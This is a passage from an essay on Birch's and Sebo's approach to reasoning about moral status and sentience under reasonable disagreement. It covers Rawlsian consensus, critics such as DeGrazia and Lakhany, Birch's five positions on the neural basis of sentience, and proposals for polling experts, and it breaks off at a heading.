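# Working with reasonable disagreement about moral status

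## What the method is, and why its authors do not settle the debates first

A being has moral status, which some philosophers call moral standing, when it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can owe it something. A child has moral status but a teacup does not, since smashing a teacup may wrong its owner but cannot wrong the cup. Harder cases, some much harder than others, include dogs, lobsters, ants, human fetuses, patients who stay unresponsive after a brain injury, and clusters of human brain cells in a laboratory dish. Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral status, scientists disagree about which beings can feel, and neither dispute seems close to being resolved.

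The philosophers Jonathan Birch, in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), and Jeff Sebo, in *The Moral Circle* (2025), propose deciding what to do while leaving both disputes open. Each identifies the views that a reasonable person could hold, then looks for conclusions that people with most or all of those views can accept.

### What might give a being moral status

The most familiar candidate is sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Some people also use the word for any conscious experience, including neutral ones like seeing a patch of grey, but Birch keeps to the narrower sense. Sentientism is the view that sentience is what gives a being moral status. According to Birch, critics in the 1970s were already using the label against Peter Singer and Richard Ryder, two early philosophical advocates for animals. Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries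 of Consideration*, states the view as a principle: "All and only sentient beings have interests worthy of moral consideration." This principle includes any crab that can suffer and excludes an oak tree, as well as a robot that pursues goals but feels nothing.

People who reject either half of that principle propose other grounds for moral status. Some think agency is enough, because a being that acts to reach goals has a stake in reaching them whether or not it feels anything. Birch raises the problem that, on this view, people would owe it to a robotic vacuum cleaner not to thwart it wantonly. Biocentrists include every living thing, even bacteria. Immanuel Kant favoured rationality, by which he meant a demanding kind of autonomy that dogs lack. He concluded that a person who tortures a dog does the dog no wrong, though the torturer may violate a duty to himself. Relational accounts base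 moral status partly on a being's ties to others, so a newborn or a pet may count because of the family or community it belongs to.

### Two kinds of doubt about an ant

When someone steps on an ant, we may be unsure whether the ant feels anything. This is descriptive uncertainty, or doubt about which beings have the features that might matter morally. Research on insect brains and behaviour bears on the question, though no experiment has settled it so far.

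Suppose the research did close it and showed that ants feel nothing. Birch notes that insects are still agents in a basic sense, because internal representations of goals, such as food they expect to find at a particular place, guide what they do. So the person with the raised foot could know everything about the ant and still wonder whether it matters to frustrate the goals of a creature that feels no frustration. This is normative uncertainty, doubt about which features give moral status or what we owe to those who have it, and no study of ants would remove it.

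Someone can also have factual doubt without normative doubt. A convinced sentientist is sure that the ant's agency alone doesn't matter morally, but is as unsure as everyone else whether the ant can feel. Birch's book deals mainly with doubt about who is sentient. Sebo wants decisions to take account of both kinds of doubt at once, and regards this as one of the few places where he and Birch may really disagree.

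### Reversing the usual order

Philosophers have usually defended a theory of moral status and then applied it. For example, the chapter *Moral Status* in David DeGrazia and Joseph Millum's *A Theory of Bioethics* (2021) sets out an account in five theses, defends it against rival accounts, and then draws out its implications for research on human embryos, rodents and great apes. This approach lets readers see which premise supports which verdict, but it gives those who reject the account no reason to accept the verdicts.

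Sebo (2024), in *The Edge of the Moral Circle*, an essay comparing the two books, says that he and Birch expect disagreement about sentience and moral status to last, and that they want to work with it "instead of – or, at least, in addition to" trying to get past it. So they start from what Birch calls the zone of reasonable disagreement, the range of views that someone responsive to evidence and argument could still hold after considering the available information. The zone excludes baseless speculation, dogmatism and abhorrent values. They then try to use only premises that people across most or all of the zone can share, and see how much they can conclude from them.

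In *The Moral Circle*, for example, Sebo starts from the premise that a being has moral standing if it can consciously experience positive and negative states and can also consciously set and pursue its own goals. He does not say which of the two abilities gives it that standing. A sentientist will accept the premise because of the feelings, and someone who thinks agency matters instead will accept it because of the goals, so they can agree that a chimpanzee has moral standing without first settling their dispute. Sebo claims only "wide agreement" for the premise, and an orthodox Kantian would still object, since a chimpanzee can pursue goals without being rational in Kant's sense.

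Birch wants a framework that all reasonable views, including Kant's, "can accept as fair". The phrase "most or all" in Sebo's description therefore covers two rather different aims. Including all reasonable views is harder and leaves fewer premises to work with.

*Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2025) proposes asking whether a crab or a patient is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority, or neither, instead of asking whether it is sentient. A sentience candidate is a system whose sentience is a realistic possibility, on evidence rich enough to design precautions. An investigation priority falls short of that, but human activity affects it and research could plausibly make it a candidate. Scientists who cannot agree on whether a system is sentient, because they hold opposed theories of consciousness, may well agree on how to classify it. The classification depends on the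 state of the evidence and a judgement about when ignoring that evidence becomes irresponsible.

### From two papers to two books

Both authors started from practical questions. Birch published "Animal Sentience and the Precautionary Principle" in 2017. In a reply, *What if all animals are sentient?*, Arthur Reber read Birch as proposing a threshold that an animal must reach before precaution applies. Reber argued that every animal has already reached it, since on his theory even single cells are conscious. Joel Marks rejected the project's assumptions. He held that animal ethics is primarily about liberation rather than welfare, and that science is largely irrelevant to progress in it. Better experiments on crabs would not have resolved either objection. By 2024 Birch counted biopsychism, the view that all living things are conscious, among the reasonable hypotheses, so long as its defenders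 present it as speculation.

Sebo began with a 2015 online essay, "Reconsider the Lobster", which grew into his 2018 paper "The Moral Problem of Other Minds", on how to treat beings when one cannot tell whether they are sentient. Sebo and Birch wrote their books independently. They noticed how similar the work was only in the year before publication and began to collaborate, but the books were already, as Sebo puts it, "more or less locked in". He takes the resemblance as a sign of ideas whose time has come. It is some evidence for that, though they are only two philosophers and they read much of the same literature. The discussion since has been lively, and the journal *Animal Sentience* lists more than twenty commentaries on Birch's précis.

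### The model in Rawls

Birch takes the idea that people can agree on a principle without agreeing on why it holds from the American political philosopher John Rawls, particularly his *Political Liberalism* (1993). Rawls started from what he called reasonable pluralism, the view that people in a free society who reason carefully and in good faith will go on holding incompatible religious, moral and philosophical doctrines. Even without stupidity or selfishness, people would disagree because the evidence on deep questions is complicated, they weigh the same considerations differently, and their lives have taught them different things. If that is right, waiting for everyone to converge on one doctrine is hopeless, because only force could make them do so.

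Rawls's answer was an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on a principle but each accept it for their own reasons. Freedom of worship is the standard example. A believer may support it because forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because people should run their own lives. An overlapping consensus differs from a truce, in which each side tolerates the other only until it is strong enough to stop. The believer would still support free worship if believers became the majority.

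Birch hopes for a consensus of this kind about suffering. In *The Edge of Sentience*, an interview on the podcast Overthink, he describes the principle as a duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering, whether on purpose or through negligence.

The model does not carry over unchanged, though. Rawls asked how citizens should treat each other, and he took it as given who the citizens were. They were free and equal, and being reasonable partly meant recognising each other as such. A doctrine on which some citizens counted for nothing was therefore unreasonable. When the question is who counts, the test of reasonableness cannot assume an answer without taking sides in the dispute that the method is supposed to leave open. So a view on which animals have no moral status may pass as reasonable and then help to set the terms of their protection.

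Another difficulty is that every party to the consensus is human, so the beings with the most to lose, such as lobsters, depend on people to object for them. In Rawls's case, by contrast, the people who must be able to accept a principle are those who will live under it, and a citizen who gets a terrible deal can refuse. John Adenitire raises both points in a commentary on Birch. He admires the book and its effect on British law, but he fears that searching for overlap leads to a lowest common denominator, and that Birch lowers it further by including academic positions that deny animals moral status.

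Rawls is of limited help here. He acknowledged a duty of compassion towards animals but did not extend justice to them, and the philosophers Birch cites disagree about what this tension shows. Some see it as a problem for theories of animal rights, under which the state would enforce a contested morality. Others think it casts doubt on the foundations of Rawls's liberalism.

Sebo borrows a different device from Rawls, which deals more directly with the missing party. At the end of *The Moral Circle*, he asks readers to imagine being born into a future where digital minds hold power and are unsure whether biological minds matter, and to consider which principle they would want those minds to follow. This proves little as an argument, since someone certain that lobsters feel nothing will deny that a lobster has a perspective to imagine. Sebo makes the more modest claim that the exercise can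 help us be a bit more impartial.

Birch also extends Rawls's model to cover scientific disagreement. Rawls was concerned with differences of doctrine, but people who disagree about a crab's moral status disagree about neuroscience too, so Birch needs agreement on which scientific theories to take seriously as well as on what is wrong.

### The case for settling the theory first

DeGrazia is the most useful critic here because he wants much the same things from policy as Birch. DeGrazia (2020) defines sentience as the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experiences, as Birch does. In his 2026 commentary, "From the edge to the grounds of 'sentientism'", DeGrazia supports Birch's project. He observes that Birch himself thinks sentience is fundamentally important but tries to stay neutral among reasonable moral views, whereas DeGrazia would rather defend the fundamental importance of sentience.

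DeGrazia does so at length in *Investigating Moral Status* (2026), which Cambridge University Press is due to publish on 31 October. The book follows the usual order of work on a large scale. It sets out seven criteria for judging accounts of moral status and then examines the rivals: humanism, which favours human beings as such; accounts that require personhood; and accounts that look to life, agency or sentience. DeGrazia concludes that any viable account will have sentience at its core.

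There are several reasons to settle the debates first, and an example in Birch's own chapter on ethics illustrates one. A chief executive emails his farmers an order to pack their chickens more tightly to save money. Kant objects to cruelty because it wears away a person's fellow feeling, but Birch points out that sending an email may not do that. If it doesn't, then on Kant's view the executive has done nothing wrong, however badly the chickens fare. Birch thinks it fair to doubt such a view and admits he is tempted to rule out a closely related one as unreasonable, but he keeps this family of views inside the zone of reasonable disagreement. A sentientist can reasonably ask why, because if the argument against Kant is good, requiring the shared principles to satisfy his position, among others, lets a mistake influence what happens to the chickens.

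The neutral method is also less neutral than it may look. Birch builds his framework around sentience, which a biocentrist would not have put at the centre. And he holds that any reasonable biocentrist must let the smallest interest of one sentient being, such as a dog, outweigh the gravest interests of any number of non-sentient microbes. This is a substantive claim about what matters, which he supports with the case of a vet who hesitates, for the bacteria's sake, to give a dog antibiotics. But if drawing the boundary of reasonable disagreement requires moral argument anyway, DeGrazia's policy of arguing openly, with stated criteria and every rival view considered, starts to look more candid.

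A theory would also give reasons in cases that shared principles don't cover. Birch concedes that principles everyone can accept will be "very thin". If someone grows a cluster of human brain cells unlike anything in nature, a worked-out account of why suffering matters might give us some idea of what we owe it and how much, while the points on which Kantians and utilitarians agree may give us very little.

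### Decisions fall due before the theory is settled

Even if DeGrazia is right and everyone comes to agree with him, many questions will remain open. He sketches three ethical theories that build on the sentientist core in different ways. Sentientists also disagree about why sentience confers moral status. *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View* (2025) rejects two explanations, that consciousness is valuable to whoever has it and that sentience brings a capacity for welfare, in favour of a third, that sentience brings a level of welfare. The core itself is still disputed too. Joshua Shepherd argues that moral status does not require consciousness at all, and Walter Veit and Browning respond to his arguments in *Defending Sentientism*.

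Agreement on sentientism would remove the normative doubt about ants, but not the descriptive doubt about whether they are sentient. According to a forum summary of *Ethics without sentience*, François Kammerer takes the point further, arguing that sentientists replace the hard question of who has moral status with the apparently easier question of who is sentient, which produces just as much intractable disagreement.

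People have to act while these debates continue. After Britain left the European Union, whose Lisbon Treaty recognises animals as sentient, the government promised a law requiring ministers to consider how their decisions affect animal welfare. The first draft covered only vertebrates, and welfare organisations objected that it left out octopuses, crabs and lobsters. The environment department then commissioned a team led by Birch, which reviewed over three hundred studies and recommended including the cephalopod molluscs (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish) and the decapod crustaceans (crabs, lobsters, true shrimps). The government amended its bill, which became the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. Birch acknowledges that his team never reached certainty, but waiting for it would also have been a decision, and under the first draft it would have excluded these animals from the law.

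Doctors have less time than ministers to wait for the right theory of consciousness. Birch opens his book with the case of Kate Bainbridge, who at 26 fell ill with an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord and lay unresponsive for about five months. Her clinicians had to treat her without waiting for the theory to be settled. They presumed that she was unconscious, and nobody told her about her feeding tube. She later recovered enough to use a keyboard, and described trying to hold her breath to escape the pain of suction through her mouth.

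Birch would wait and fund research first when a scientific consensus is possible in principle and nothing forces an early choice. His example is medical AI for cancer screening, since further trials can show whether it is accurate. He thinks questions about sentience meet neither condition, because some decisions are urgent and the disagreements are too deep for the next round of studies to resolve. His claim about the disagreements is a forecast and could turn out wrong, but the record so far supports it, at least in ethics. DeGrazia published *Taking Animals Seriously* in 1996, and thirty years later he still has to answer the rival accounts.

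Deadlines alone do not justify Birch and Sebo's method, because a minister in a hurry could instead pick the best-defended theory available, which might well be sentientism, and act on it. Birch and Sebo have somewhat different reasons for rejecting that approach. Birch is writing about public policy, and he does not want to announce his own ethical views and recommend that the whole of society conform to them. A law binds people who reject sentientism as well as people who hold it, and he wants both groups to be able to accept that the law was made fairly. Sebo, who writes as much about ethics and the long run as about legislation, appeals to humility, because one's favourite theory of moral status may be false and a being that it excludes may still matter.

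DeGrazia can accept much of this. A philosopher can argue for sentientism and support cautious laws on lobsters in the meantime, and Sebo's "in addition to" leaves room for both. The two projects still differ on how much influence a view should have once there are good arguments against it. For Birch, that depends on whether the view is merely mistaken or also unreasonable.

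## Deciding which views count as reasonable

The boundary of the zone of reasonable disagreement depends on what Birch means by a reasonable person. Such a person responds to evidence and argument, respects science on the whole while perhaps doubting some of its results, and wants to reach agreement with opponents. They are not wantonly reckless, and their values are not completely abhorrent. This describes a temperament more than a set of opinions, so it doesn't yet tell us which opinions to exclude. Birch admits that the description is a little abstract and adds three caricatures.

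### Three people nobody would take seriously

Suppose someone insists that you soak your hands in orange juice for five minutes before using antibacterial soap, to anaesthetise the bacteria. You can't refute him with a complete theory of sentience, because nobody has one. Birch objects that the man wants you to change how you live but has no evidence. If evidence were unnecessary, someone else could tell you to wear gloves on Tuesdays because bacteria enjoy them on that day.

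Another person insists that Descartes was right to link consciousness to the pineal gland, a small structure in the centre of the brain, and refuses to read anything that disagrees. The hypothesis was sensible in its day, but we now know that the gland produces melatonin, which helps regulate the body's daily rhythms, and that damage to it does not impair conscious experience. Plenty of reasonable people hold false views, but this person is being unreasonable because they no longer respond to evidence.

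The last caricature is the view that humanity should maximise the suffering of all animals, because a top predator should inspire maximum fear. Birch thinks we can all recognise some views as so abhorrent that we may reject them without discussion, so he doesn't rely on an ethical theory here.

Hardly anyone holds these views, so they offer limited guidance on difficult cases. The soap example matters most later on, because the man's fault lies in what he recommends. Birch does not object to people wondering in a pub or a seminar whether bacteria feel pain. He pictures the zone of reasonable disagreement as a more serious place, like a parliamentary committee room or an operating theatre, where people set aside speculation that has no evidence behind it. He then includes several highly speculative views in the zone, which has confused some of his readers.

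### Mind and body

Most philosophers of mind are materialists, who think that conscious experience is grounded in physical things such as brains. They disagree about whether the word "consciousness" picks out one natural kind or several. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Sid Kouider and Hakwan Lau, for example, think the word is used for two distinct abilities: making information available across the brain for flexible use, and monitoring one's own processing. If they are right, there may be no further fact about which ability is the real feeling. It would then be unclear which one matters morally. Birch counts the view as reasonable even though he can see no acceptable way to resolve that question.

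Epiphenomenalists think that brain states produce experiences but that experiences have no physical effects. William James gave an argument against them in 1890 that Birch still finds persuasive. Pain and pleasure closely match what harms and benefits an animal, and natural selection could have produced this match only if feelings affected what animals did. Otherwise, burning might just as easily have felt pleasant and breathing painful. Birch concludes that epiphenomenalism is very unlikely but coherent, and keeps it in the zone. He excludes the attitude of the behaviourist John B. Watson, who insisted that consciousness obviously has no effect on behaviour. So whether someone is in the zone can depend on how they hold a view as well as on the view itself.

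Interactionist dualists believe that irreducibly mental causes influence the brain. John Eccles, a Nobel laureate who studied synapses (the junctions between neurons), developed a version with Friedrich Beck in which the mind alters the odds of a quantum event at the synapse. Their hypothesis implied that temperature should not affect how often a synapse releases its chemical signal, but experiments showed that it does. Birch regards that version as refuted but the general view as still reasonable. He counts it in the view's favour that people can test versions of it.

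Birch also counts Russellian monism as reasonable. Russellian monists think that some fundamental particles have a very simple form of experience or a precursor of it, though they still have to explain how countless tiny experiences combine into a single mind. But Birch rejects the view that rocks feel pleasure and pain, because pains show signs of a long evolutionary history tied to the needs of living things.

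Birch accepts biopsychism as a reasonable speculative hypothesis, along with the full version of integrated information theory, which links consciousness to the degree of causal integration in a system. The theory's leading proponents also claim that conscious minds are the foundation of reality and that neurons exist only in a derivative sense. Some critics call the theory pseudoscience. Birch prefers "outlier", because its explanations are so unlike those of mainstream neuroscience that scientists struggle to test both in a common framework. He thinks people may propose the full version but should not describe it as empirically supported.

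Birch finds reasonable people on every side of some further disputes that cut across all these positions. Philosophers disagree about whether a conscious being needs a body and the ability to act, whether reproducing the brain's large-scale organisation in another material would be enough for consciousness, and whether there is a sharp line between having no experience and having a little.

### Ethics and religion

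The ethical part of Birch's map includes sentientists, biocentrists and people who base moral status on agency or rationality. It also includes two broad religious traditions and ecocentrists, who put the needs of whole ecosystems ahead of those of individuals.

One example is the idea of stewardship in Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Genesis gives humanity "dominion" over other animals, but some scholars think this is a poor translation of a Hebrew word that suggests a shepherd's relation to a flock. The Talmud records a debate about a verse telling people to help an enemy's overburdened donkey. Both sides accepted a duty to prevent animal suffering, but they disagreed about whether it came from scripture or from rabbinic decree.

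The other is ahimsa, or non-violence, in the religions of India. Jain ascetics sweep the ground ahead of them to avoid stepping on insects, while most Tibetan Buddhists eat meat and often cite the harsh conditions of the plateau. Birch spent a week with Tibetan monks in 2023, hoping to find an outlook that many Western atheists could share once a few metaphysical commitments were dropped. He found that the cycle of rebirth was central to how the monks understood sentience. He counts the tradition as reasonable, including its belief in rebirth, without asking for the sort of evidence he asked of the man with the orange juice.

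Peter Carruthers's view is a harder case for Birch. In *The Animals Issue* (1992), Carruthers argued that cruelty to animals is wrong because it expresses bad character and offends animal lovers. He also thought that concern for animals distracts people from human need, and he wanted to reverse its growth. Birch doubts that Carruthers still believes this. Birch was tempted to rule out the view, which is related to Kant's, but he includes it because he wants the zone of reasonable disagreement to have room for good-faith defences of existing practices. He would exclude an ethical outlook only if it is so dogmatic, baseless or malevolent that it derails debate. Adenitire objects that this standard is too lenient.

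The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong complain in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2026) that they cannot tell where the ethical boundary lies. They find only one moral theory, about maximising animal suffering, that Birch places beyond the pale. They also note his remark that it would be beyond the pale to leave a vet free to choose between a dog and the bacteria infecting it.

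Birch's treatment of bacteria makes it harder to tell where he draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable views. As noted earlier, he requires reasonable biocentrists to put the dog first however many bacteria there are. But he also discusses people who think agency is enough for moral status, some of whom might let enough unfeeling robotic vacuum cleaners outweigh a grave interest of a sentient animal. Birch calls the consequences repugnant and compares them to a vet siding with the bacteria, yet he keeps this position in the zone of reasonable disagreement, describing it as "not easy to defend". If that position is reasonable, it is hard to see why letting bacteria outweigh an animal should be any less so. The difference seems to come from how strongly Birch reacts to each case.

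Birch claims that every reasonable ethical view condemns gratuitous suffering, but nobody can check this without knowing which views are reasonable. A vague boundary would matter less if he only wanted to encourage tolerance.

### Why the science stays open

Birch starts with blindsight to show how scientists can share evidence and still disagree. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. When researchers make them guess about objects there, they do much better than chance. One man who reported being completely blind walked down a long corridor and steered around the obstacles.

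Most researchers take blindsight to be vision without consciousness. It is hard to learn from blindsight what consciousness adds, because its visual pathway differs from the normal one in many ways and no one can tell which difference accounts for the missing experience. Experience could be missing because the visual areas are damaged, or because areas at the front of the brain no longer receive information from them.

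Ian Phillips doubts that people with blindsight lack visual experience. He thinks their conscious vision is so degraded that they report it as nothing. The best-known patient, GY, once described a moving stimulus as a black shadow on a black background. Matthias Michel and Lau reply that GY also performs well with stationary objects, and says he has no awareness of those at all. Birch thinks most researchers are right to resist Phillips's account, but he places it inside the zone because it is a fair reading of the data. If it is correct, the midbrain, a much older structure beneath the cortex, might be enough for simple visual experience.

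The same thing happens with emotion. Jaak Panksepp argued that raw feelings such as fear and rage arise in the midbrain. He pointed out that electrical stimulation below the cortex produces coherent emotional behaviour in rats, while stimulation of the neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, rarely does. Damage to one small midbrain region leaves animals unresponsive, but rats that lost their neocortex soon after birth still play mostly normally.

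Joseph LeDoux can accept all of Panksepp's findings. He thinks that circuits below the cortex drive defensive behaviour unconsciously and that a conscious feeling requires further processing in the cortex. Panksepp's experiments show what the lower circuits do, but not whether their activity feels like anything. Birch includes both Panksepp's theory and LeDoux's in the zone of reasonable disagreement, but excludes certainty about either.

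### Five positions for practical use

By this point the zone contains so many views that it gives a minister little help. Birch therefore asks which views about the brain deserve serious attention when a decision will affect real lives. He borrows the idea of a meta-consensus from political theory, where it means agreement on the range of reasonable policies among people who disagree about which is best. A scientific meta-consensus is agreement on which scientific views to take seriously in practice, without agreement on which is true. Birch proposes one that includes five positions.

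- **R1.** Sentience requires brain mechanisms that only primates have, such as those in a part of the prefrontal cortex that expanded greatly in primates. A monkey may feel pain, but a dog does not. Edmund Rolls's theory, which ties consciousness to a sophisticated kind of thought, belongs here.
- **R2.** Sentience requires mechanisms distinctive of the mammalian neocortex. Dogs and rats may have it, but birds do not. Eccles's proposal falls here, because he located the mind's influence in certain large neurons of the neocortex.
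- **R3.** Mammals need a neocortex to be sentient, but other animals can use a different structure that does a similar job, such as the region in birds called the pallium. This is the natural home for global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely among its systems.
- **R4.** Even mammals can have a minimal form of sentience without the neocortex, thanks to mechanisms centred on the midbrain. Animals without backbones have no sentience, so a trout may feel pain and a crab does not.
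- **R5.** The midbrain can be enough, as in R4, and so can structures that do a similar job in other animals, such as the central complex in an insect's brain. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein defend a version of this. Panksepp's theory is compatible with either R4 or R5.

The list runs only roughly from less inclusive to more inclusive, although Birch thinks everyone should be able to agree that it follows this order. If some structure in an octopus does a similar job to the neocortex, the octopus could be sentient according to R3, but R4 excludes every animal without a backbone. So a policymaker can't assume that each step along the list only adds animals, and has to look at the evidence for each kind of animal.

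The list also excludes some views, including the view that sentience requires language. People who lose their language after a brain injury and later recover it can often describe vividly what they experienced in between. People born without a cerebellum, which is at the back and base of the brain, have trouble controlling their movements but can otherwise develop normally. This counts against the cerebellum being the seat of consciousness, although someone going by neuron counts alone would probably choose it, since it has about 69 billion neurons to the cortex's 16 billion. Birch also excludes the view that a spinal cord can feel without a brain. He is confident enough to set such views aside when the stakes are grave, but he does not claim absolute certainty.

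Transplant medicine already works this way. A brain-dead patient's spinal cord may keep functioning, and a biopsychist might suppose that the remaining tissue feels something. But the law lets doctors remove the organs of registered donors, and Birch says that courts will not entertain arguments for biopsychism in such cases. This is good evidence of a shared limit at the inclusive end of the list, but it doesn't show that researchers who think only mammals feel anything would agree to take R5 seriously about insects.

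For the rest of the range, Birch makes a proposal, mostly about what everyone "should" be able to recognise. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that he discusses reputable theorists who deny his supposed consensus. Their objection would be decisive if he were reporting that everyone already agrees. It is weaker against a recommendation, but then he needs to explain why the dissenters ought to agree.

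Birch explains why a biopsychist ought to accept the meta-consensus. It is a claim about present evidence, so a biopsychist can believe that every cell feels something, admit that she can't yet show it, and agree that courts should not act on it until she can. She may hope that new evidence will widen the range. Similarly, a materialist who expects science to replace the word "sentience" with several more precise terms can accept the list for now.

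### Is biopsychism in the zone or not?

In *Walking the Tightrope* (2026), the philosopher Farhan Lakhany says that Birch includes biopsychism in the zone of reasonable disagreement. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, citing page 62 of Birch's book, say that Birch calls it merely speculative and so places it outside the zone.

Lakhany reads Birch correctly. On that page Birch calls biopsychism "a reasonable but highly speculative hypothesis", and his map of the zone includes it as "Biopsychism-as-hypothesis". It is easy to see why someone might think he excludes it, though, because he had said that people leave evidence-free speculation at the door of the zone. When he later defends the five positions, he returns to that image and says this is the boundary he is trying to draw, but by then he is using it to keep biopsychism out of decisions.

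Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong are right that, in practice, plants and single-celled organisms are neither sentience candidates nor investigation priorities in Birch's framework, even though it may be reasonable to wonder whether they are sentient.

Part of the trouble is that Birch describes the zone as a space of reasonable bases for proposed actions. If biopsychism is in the zone, a biopsychist's proposal to protect plants should be considered, but Birch would turn her away much as he did the man with the orange juice. The book would be more consistent if the zone covered what people may reasonably believe, and the meta-consensus covered what they may base policy on. Birch already treats biopsychism this way for most of the book.

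### Lakhany's dilemma

Separating belief from policy in this way doesn't answer Lakhany's objection that the framework cannot both stay neutral about the metaphysics of consciousness and guide action. A standard broad enough to be neutral would make all living things candidates, so it would give no guidance. A standard that requires scientific evidence does guide action, but biopsychists regard that evidence as irrelevant, so Lakhany thinks the standard is itself a theoretical commitment of the kind Birch set out to avoid.

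Birch agrees that the broad standard is useless. He says that if an inability to rule out sentience were enough, "nothing would be ruled out". He therefore needs to defend the scientific standard, and his defence is fairly good. His definition of a reasonable person includes respect for scientific evidence, so he never claimed to be neutral about whether evidence matters. Requiring evidence of sentience does not mean siding with those who deny it, just as a court that requires evidence of guilt is not siding with the defendant.

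However, the comparison with a court works only if both sides agree about what counts as evidence. People without a cerebellum can still think and talk about their experiences, so Birch concludes that consciousness does not come from the cerebellum. A biopsychist could reply that this tells us about the experiences people can report, and leaves open whether cerebellar tissue has some feeling of its own. Birch cannot easily dismiss this reply, because he accepts in his discussion of blindsight that a lack of report cannot conclusively establish a lack of experience. His standard does assume that brain injuries and people's reports are good guides to where consciousness occurs.

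Lakhany is therefore right that the framework is not fully neutral. But the assumption is very modest. Materialists and many dualists can share it, and a science of consciousness would hardly be possible without something like it. Birch would lose little by stating it as a commitment.

Some people who attribute sentience very widely may be willing to agree with Birch. In *Sentient plants?*, a defender of sentience in species without nervous systems concedes that critics were right that he gave no supporting data, and offers a partial remedy. Others are less likely to call their view a speculation. *Living and Experiencing Response to Commentaries* says that Reber, František Baluška, William Miller and Anne Sophie Meincke clearly state that all living beings are sentient. Birch thinks that biopsychists make a significant error if they claim certainty, or evidence as strong as that for the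 leading scientific theories. But someone who makes either claim has no reason of her own to accept the meta-consensus.

The journal's list of responses to Birch's précis does not include a reply to Lakhany. *Sentience and the science-policy nexus* (Birch, 2025), a response to other critics, comes closest to an answer. It describes his book as being about what to do when a decision forces us to draw a "pragmatic line" between the sentient and the non-sentient, which makes it clearer that he isn't offering a theory of consciousness. But he still needs a reason to draw the line in one place rather than another, and for that he relies on the scientific evidence that Lakhany asks about.

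### Are midbrain theories speculative too?

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong raise a different objection to where Birch draws the line. They point out that some scientists take certain evidence to support sentience in plants and bacteria. If Birch can dismiss that as speculation, they ask, why not dismiss midbrain theories too? The answer matters because the case for insect sentience would be far weaker without R4 and R5, and Birch also relies on midbrain mechanisms in the case for fish.

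The two cases are more alike than Birch might like. Panksepp's opponents accept that the midbrain produces emotional behaviour, and biopsychism's opponents accept that every living cell responds to things that attract or repel it, but both groups deny that this shows feeling. No one has found an experiment to settle either dispute.

But the midbrain is part of a kind of brain that we know can be conscious, because we have one. Researchers can stimulate it, damage it and compare the results with what human patients report. These comparisons are inconclusive, but they give scientists some way to connect the midbrain with experience, which they don't have for bacteria. Evan Thompson, who works in the tradition from which much recent biopsychism comes, found that a well-known passage claiming that every cell is conscious stated a conviction without arguing for it. So Birch can defend treating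 midbrain theories and biopsychism differently, though the difference is one of degree and someone has to judge how much evidence is enough.

In a commentary on plants, Birch makes a similar comparison with octopuses. People use words like "choice" to describe how flexibly plants develop. Animals also develop flexibly, but no one takes that as evidence of sentience, because sentience in animals is a product of development and doesn't guide it. In octopuses, however, researchers have clearly demonstrated signs of pain first used in studies of mammals, and have identified plausible neural structures for sentience. Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Paco Calvo, who proposed in 2023 that plants might be sentient, warn about double standards in their reply to commentators. They are right to worry about tests designed for mammals, since a plant could hardly pass one that looks for neural structures. This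 gives Birch a reason to want tests suited to plants, but it isn't evidence that plants are sentient.

### Counting experts instead

In a footnote, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest a standard that might spare Birch these judgements. A species could count as a sentience candidate if more than 20 percent of academics in the relevant fields think there is a more than 20 percent chance that it is sentient. They offer this as a possible friendly amendment and acknowledge that it would need a procedure, perhaps a democratic one, for choosing the experts and the thresholds.

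The thresholds are appealing because anyone could check whether a view meets them, but they can give strange results. Suppose 21 out of 100 academics give crab sentience a 21 percent chance and the other 79 give it none. Crabs qualify with an average credence below 5 percent. If all 100 give it a 19 percent chance, crabs fail, even though the average is about four times as high. We might want this result if the aim is to stop a majority from silencing a serious minority, but we might also think that a worry everyone shares should count for more.

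Identifying the relevant academics is also hard. Birch reports that research on conscious vision has concentrated on primates, that research on emotion has relied chiefly on rats, and that the two groups of researchers often pay little attention to each other's subject. A poll about crabs would include many people who have never studied a crab if it surveyed consciousness scientists, and many who have never studied consciousness if it surveyed crab biologists. Polling only people who study sentience in crabs doesn't help much, because many of them will already have thought the subject worth studying when they chose it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong warn that if experts decide which views a panel of citizens may consider, that crucial first step is no longer democratic.

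We can't get the answer from public statements either. In LSE's *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, Birch mentions the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which he co-organised and which 290 scientists and philosophers signed. The organisers wanted to capture a "sea change" in scientific attitudes. But we can't work out what percentage of a field agrees from a list of signatures, since it leaves out everyone who declined to sign or never heard of the declaration.

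If attitudes are changing, a standard based on opinion will change with them. That is fine when the cause is new evidence, but opinion can also follow scientific culture. Behaviourists shaped that culture for a long time, and a poll of psychologists in Watson's heyday might have found very few who gave rats a 20 percent chance of being conscious. Birch (Oxford University Press, 2024) recalls that until the 1980s surgeons routinely operated on newborn babies without anaesthesia, partly because they doubted that newborns could feel pain. A poll of those surgeons might have found little concern about the practice.

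Birch's standard might also have failed the newborns, because the same surgeons would have been judging the evidence. But a critic could have shown them evidence they had overlooked or weighed badly. Under the 20 percent rule, a critic who was right about the evidence could still have to wait for enough of her colleagues to change their minds.

A poll would be more useful for checking whether Birch's meta-consensus exists. Researchers could say which of the five positions they would take seriously when deciding policy, and whether they would add any others. When Birch sets out the five positions, he argues from the published literature and cites no such survey.

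## Finding moral principles that all the reasonable views accept

Even if scientists agreed to take all five of Birch's positions seriously, and so accepted that a crab might feel pain, a fishmonger about to boil one would still need a moral reason to care. Birch looks for a reason that a utilitarian, a Jain and an orthodox Kantian could each accept. He starts from several earlier attempts to write down what people already agree on about how to treat animals.

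### Earlier attempts

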